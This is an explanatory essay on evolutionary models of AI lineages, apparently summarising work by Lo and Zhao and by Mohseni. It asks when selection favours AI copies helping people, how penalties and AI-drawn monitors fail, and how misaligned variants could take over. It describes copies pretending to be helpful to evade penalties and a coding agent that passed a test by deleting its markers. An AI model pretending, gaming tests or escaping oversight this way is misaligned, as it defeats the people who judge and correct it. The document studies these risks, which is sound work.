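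In a normal generation, helping costs the lineage copies. But with probability p a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or the data centres, hits every copy at once. The lineage can then restore itself to some extent, which gives each copy h_A successors, and people can add h_H successors to each copy they choose to restore. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they single out helpful copies. The average number of successors per copy is:

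| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy that helps | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Copy that doesn't help | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Helping slightly reduces a lineage's growth in most generations but helps it recover when a failure strikes. Suppose failures strike in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02) and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent (c = 0.10). Suppose also that people judge copies correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that a lineage can restore itself one twentieth as well as people can restore it. After fifty typical generations, which include one failure, lineages that started at the same size compare as follows.

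| Share of copies that help | Size after 50 generations, relative to a lineage that never helps |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 9% | 1.16 |
| 20% | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.06 |

Lo and Zhao derive the best share exactly. Writing k for h_A/h_H, the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to people's, it is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of the insurance, here 0.20. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful copies get through people's mistakes, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. Both come to 0.054 here, which leaves 0.091. Selection favours some helping, but the copies in the winning lineage still put themselves first ten times out of eleven.

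### Why a shared benefit doesn't count

A lineage that makes people healthier and richer can help them build more data centres for AI, but this benefits every lineage, so it gives the helpful one no advantage over its rivals. Suppose one lineage's public health work doubles the number of copies that all lineages leave. The helpful lineage still leaves only 0.9 copies for each one that a selfish rival leaves. After ten generations, its size relative to that rival has fallen to 35 per cent of its starting value, the same as without the doubling.

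Lo and Zhao prove that if people restore helpful and unhelpful AI copies equally often, selection favours giving people no help at all, however much AI lineages gain from a thriving human population. In Cleanup, selection likewise did not favour the agents that cleaned the aquifer when the program matched agents at random.

People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the reward is a share B of a copy's normal yield, selection favours helping by every copy once

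(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 11 per cent covers a cost of 10 per cent, so the lineage gains from helping even if failures never happen. The insurance argument is needed only when people's rewards don't fully cover the cost of helping.

### The two thresholds

Without such rewards, selection favours some helping only if people's accuracy is above

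s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + k) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For a given accuracy, the same condition sets a ceiling on self-restoration. Helping disappears once k reaches

k_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the numerical case, selection favours objectives that serve people only if people are right at least 89 per cent of the time (s_min = 0.1229/0.138). If they are right 95 per cent of the time, the lineage's ability to restore itself must be at most 13 per cent of people's ability to restore it (k_max = 0.184 − 0.05).

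Neither condition can fully make up for the other. Even perfect judges cannot sustain helping once k reaches 20 per cent, and a lineage that cannot restore itself at all stops helping if accuracy falls to 85 per cent. Reliable technology makes helping harder to sustain, because insurance against failures has little value when they are rare. If failures occur in one generation out of 200 instead of one out of 50, people need to be 99.98 per cent accurate instead of 89 per cent.

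### How AI can stop needing support

A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping people. Both protect it against failures, so selection favours whichever restores more copies per unit of resources. For helping, this rate is (2s − 1)h_H/c, which is nine times h_H in the numerical case. Lo and Zhao show that when the rate for self-restoration rises above this, helping drops abruptly to zero, because the backups then provide all the protection that is worth the resources.

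Dependence on people can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share shrinks as the AI population grows. In the numerical case, helping disappears once the population is 2.7 times its original size. If each copy leaves 1.5 successors in a normal generation, the population reaches that size after three generations without a failure.

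If a lineage that never helps can keep growing without humans restoring it, the population eventually stays above the limit permanently, and helping cannot return. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the population, and helping may return each time the support per copy recovers.

### How people can stop giving it

Finding out which copies are helpful takes time and money. If the benefits of better AI behaviour reach everyone, each person does best by leaving the judging to others. Suppose careful people are right 95 per cent of the time and everyone else restores copies at random. Then 87 per cent of people would have to be careful for the average accuracy to reach 89 per cent.

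Lo and Zhao treat careful judging as an inherited trait that slightly lowers a person's own growth. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among people removes the trait. It can last if careful judges keep some of the benefit for themselves, but it may need a critical mass from the start, because a few careful judges cannot change how AI behaves, so they gain nothing from their effort.

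This part of the model is the least persuasive as a description of people. Governments can pay evaluators out of taxes, so nobody needs to inherit a preference for evaluating. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The problem could still arise between companies or countries, because each would prefer that the others pay for evaluation.

### Favoured, lasting and sufficient

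Selection may favour helping people under present conditions but stop favouring it as AI becomes self-sufficient or people stop judging it. Even if the help lasts, it may not be enough for people to survive.

To find out how much is enough, Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow steadily without AI. Helpful actions raise its growth rate, self-serving actions lower it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they become, people survive in the long run only if the share of helpful actions is above

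f_req = harm per self-serving action / (benefit per helpful action + harm per self-serving action)

If a helpful action does nine times as much good as a self-serving one does harm, f_req is 10 per cent. Selection in the numerical case favours only 9.1 per cent, and people's accuracy would have to rise from 95 to 95.7 per cent to close the gap. At any accuracy between 89 and 95.7 per cent, selection favours some helping, but the human population still dies out if AI can outgrow people without their support.

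Luck can decide whether AI becomes helpful enough for people to thrive when people's capacity to restore AI grows with their numbers. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. In one, five failures during the first human generation held AI back, which gave the human population time to grow. Its support became more valuable, and AI became helpful enough for people to thrive. In the other, only one failure occurred in that period, AI multiplied too quickly, and people declined. In 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of failures, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations.

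In this model, AI that depends entirely on people to restore it never drives them to extinction, even if it helps them very little. As people decline, they can restore fewer copies, so the next failures shrink the AI population and reduce the harm it does.

### Penalties, and what happens after them

People can also restrict copies they judge to be self-serving, for example by refusing them computing power. A weak penalty changes little because copies still benefit from serving themselves, but a stronger one can make genuine help the most successful behaviour.

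But evaluators also penalise some helpful copies by mistake, while other copies may use resources to look helpful and so avoid penalties altogether. As penalties grow, genuine helpers lose more from each mistake and pretenders lose nothing, so beyond a certain point pretenders spread faster. Sometimes no penalty is both strong enough to deter self-serving behaviour and mild enough to avoid this. If evaluators never penalised a genuine helper, raising the penalty would give pretenders no advantage, though they would still outcompete helpers if pretending took fewer resources than helping.

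When controls end, the mix of copies starts to shift towards whatever people's remaining support favours. If people then restore copies whether or not they help, and helping reduces copying by 5 per cent per generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never does, falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 generations. If people already direct their support accurately to copies that help, some helping lasts. Controls affect which lineages are common when the controls end, but not which one selection favours afterwards.

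People may gradually lose the ability to impose controls. In a further model, people can either keep skills that don't depend on AI, at some disadvantage to themselves, or rely on AI completely. Selection preserves those skills only to the extent that AI fails, so people become less able to restrain AI as it becomes more reliable.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Nobody has measured these quantities in real AI systems, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To see how often selection would favour enough help, they drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Only 2.4 per cent met the condition, even though AI could not restore itself in any of them. When people also gave rewards worth 20 per cent of a copy's normal yield, 36 per cent met it. These shares depend on the chosen ranges and aren't probabilities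 of survival, but the comparison suggests that regular rewards for help matter more than rescue after rare failures.

Selection for helping may also be very slow. In the numerical case, the best lineage gains only about 0.3 per cent per generation on one that never helps. If it started at 1 per cent of the population, it would need about 1,500 generations on average, or roughly 400 to 1,500 years, to match the other lineage's size. Lo and Zhao's own simulations of what happens after controls end took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the favoured share. Most of their population results nevertheless assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately.

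The insurance also requires copies to choose independently. If all copies in a lineage make the same choice in each generation, the lineage cannot have some copies help while others don't, so selection favours either every copy helping or none. In the numerical case it favours none. Even if people judged perfectly, helping would win only if the lineage could restore itself less than 0.6 per cent as well as people could. Copies with identical weights may well respond alike to the same situation, so assuming identical choices could be more accurate for a single widely used model.

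This account also leaves out motives. A copy that helps only to be restored would have no reason to keep helping once it could restore itself. Selection would then favour it over a copy that helps because it cares about people, since the caring copy would keep helping even though this lowered its fitness.

### Other models of mutual dependence

An earlier model, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), has a more hopeful conclusion. It predicts that reciprocal benefits will widen the range of conditions in which people and AI can coexist, while too little governance permits domination or collapse. Lo and Zhao also ask whether selection would preserve the reciprocity.

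*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) approaches the same problem through bargaining. Its standard is that people should be better off than they were before AI, rather than only survive. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. If people need 10 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before, and the AI would lose only 5 per cent of its output without them, no bargain leaves both sides better off than they would be alone.

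Competition among people weakens their bargaining position further. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Competition would probably weaken targeted support too, because people cannot withhold restoration from self-serving copies if some company will restore any copy that pays.

Mohseni also considers selection among AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned variants leave nothing. The misaligned variants spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the aligned ones give away. For example, if aligned variants give away a tenth of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, each variant caught must lose at least a fifth of its resources to prevent misaligned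 variants from spreading.

If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If monitors initially catch half of the misaligned variants and remove half of their resources, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than 60 per cent of the population and take over when they make up more. Mohseni's model has no shared failures, so it lacks the insurance that makes unrewarded help worthwhile for Lo and Zhao's lineages.

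Mohseni grants that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have might leave them alone. This objection also affects Lo and Zhao's results, because they assume that every self-serving action does some harm. Without that harm, people in their model would survive even if AI never helped them. Mohseni replies that AI with open-ended goals would want the same land, energy and materials that people need, and could outbid them without violence.

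### Three ways of adapting

All of this concerns which behaviour selection favours in the end. How quickly AI gets there depends on how its behaviour changes between generations, which is the subject of a companion paper. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mechanisms after a permanent change in the environment:

- In *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and the population changes only as better-adapted lineages outgrow the others.
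- In *Lamarckian* evolution, named after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, copies also learn and hand on what they have learned. Population-based training works in a similar way.
- In *agent-directed* evolution, an agent also produces several variants of itself in each generation, keeps the one that an evaluator rates best, and learns from there. The agent decides how many variants to try.

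In the numerical example, the best share of copies taking one of two actions rises from 40 to 60 per cent. At first, one copy in 10,000 has the new behaviour. Learning closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each generation, and a variant can close up to half of it. The table shows how long the population takes to cut its growth regret to 1 per cent of the initial level.

| Mechanism | Average number of generations |
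| --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. The model has no mutation, so if no copy started with it, the population would never adapt. Learners don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.

Lo and Zhao prove that the long-run speeds rank in this order whenever learning is effective enough, which in the example means closing more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. When learning closes only 1 per cent, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone.

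The model favours search because it assumes that every variant moves towards the target and that the evaluator always identifies the best one. In real programs, many changes make the program worse. The model's environment also changes only once. If it kept changing, an agent could spend its effort adapting to conditions that had already passed.

### More search, wrong target

An evaluator can also have the wrong target. Lo and Zhao prove that the agent then approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that trying more variants gets it there sooner. The agent's measured performance keeps improving, but its true growth regret levels off above zero.

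In the example above, the best share is 60 per cent. Suppose the evaluator's target is 85 per cent. An agent that starts at 40 per cent improves until it reaches 60 per cent, then gets worse, although its score keeps rising. It takes 37 generations to come within one percentage point of the wrong target with learning alone, and about ten with one variant per generation. Its growth regret ends at 0.18, up from 0.08 before it began to adapt, so it would have done better not to change.

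Lo and Zhao cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own programs. One descendant scored perfectly on a test for invented tool use by removing the markers the test relied on, without fixing the problem.

Selection can eventually correct such errors, because lineages with the right behaviour outgrow those that follow the evaluator. If one copy in 10,000 has the right behaviour, its lineage becomes as numerous as those at 85 per cent after about 50 generations. If the evaluator's target were 65 per cent, the mistake would slow each lineage's growth less, so the correction would take about 1,700 generations. Correction also requires some lineage to have kept the right behaviour, and there might be none if every developer used the same faulty evaluator.

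The "right" behaviour in this theorem is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which need not be what people want. Where self-serving AI grows faster than helpful AI, an evaluator that rewards helping has the wrong target by this definition, and selection would tend to reverse the evaluator's effect. But agents that search can approach an evaluator's target within a few generations, whereas selection might take centuries to reverse this. During that time, what evaluators reward would influence AI behaviour far more than selection would.
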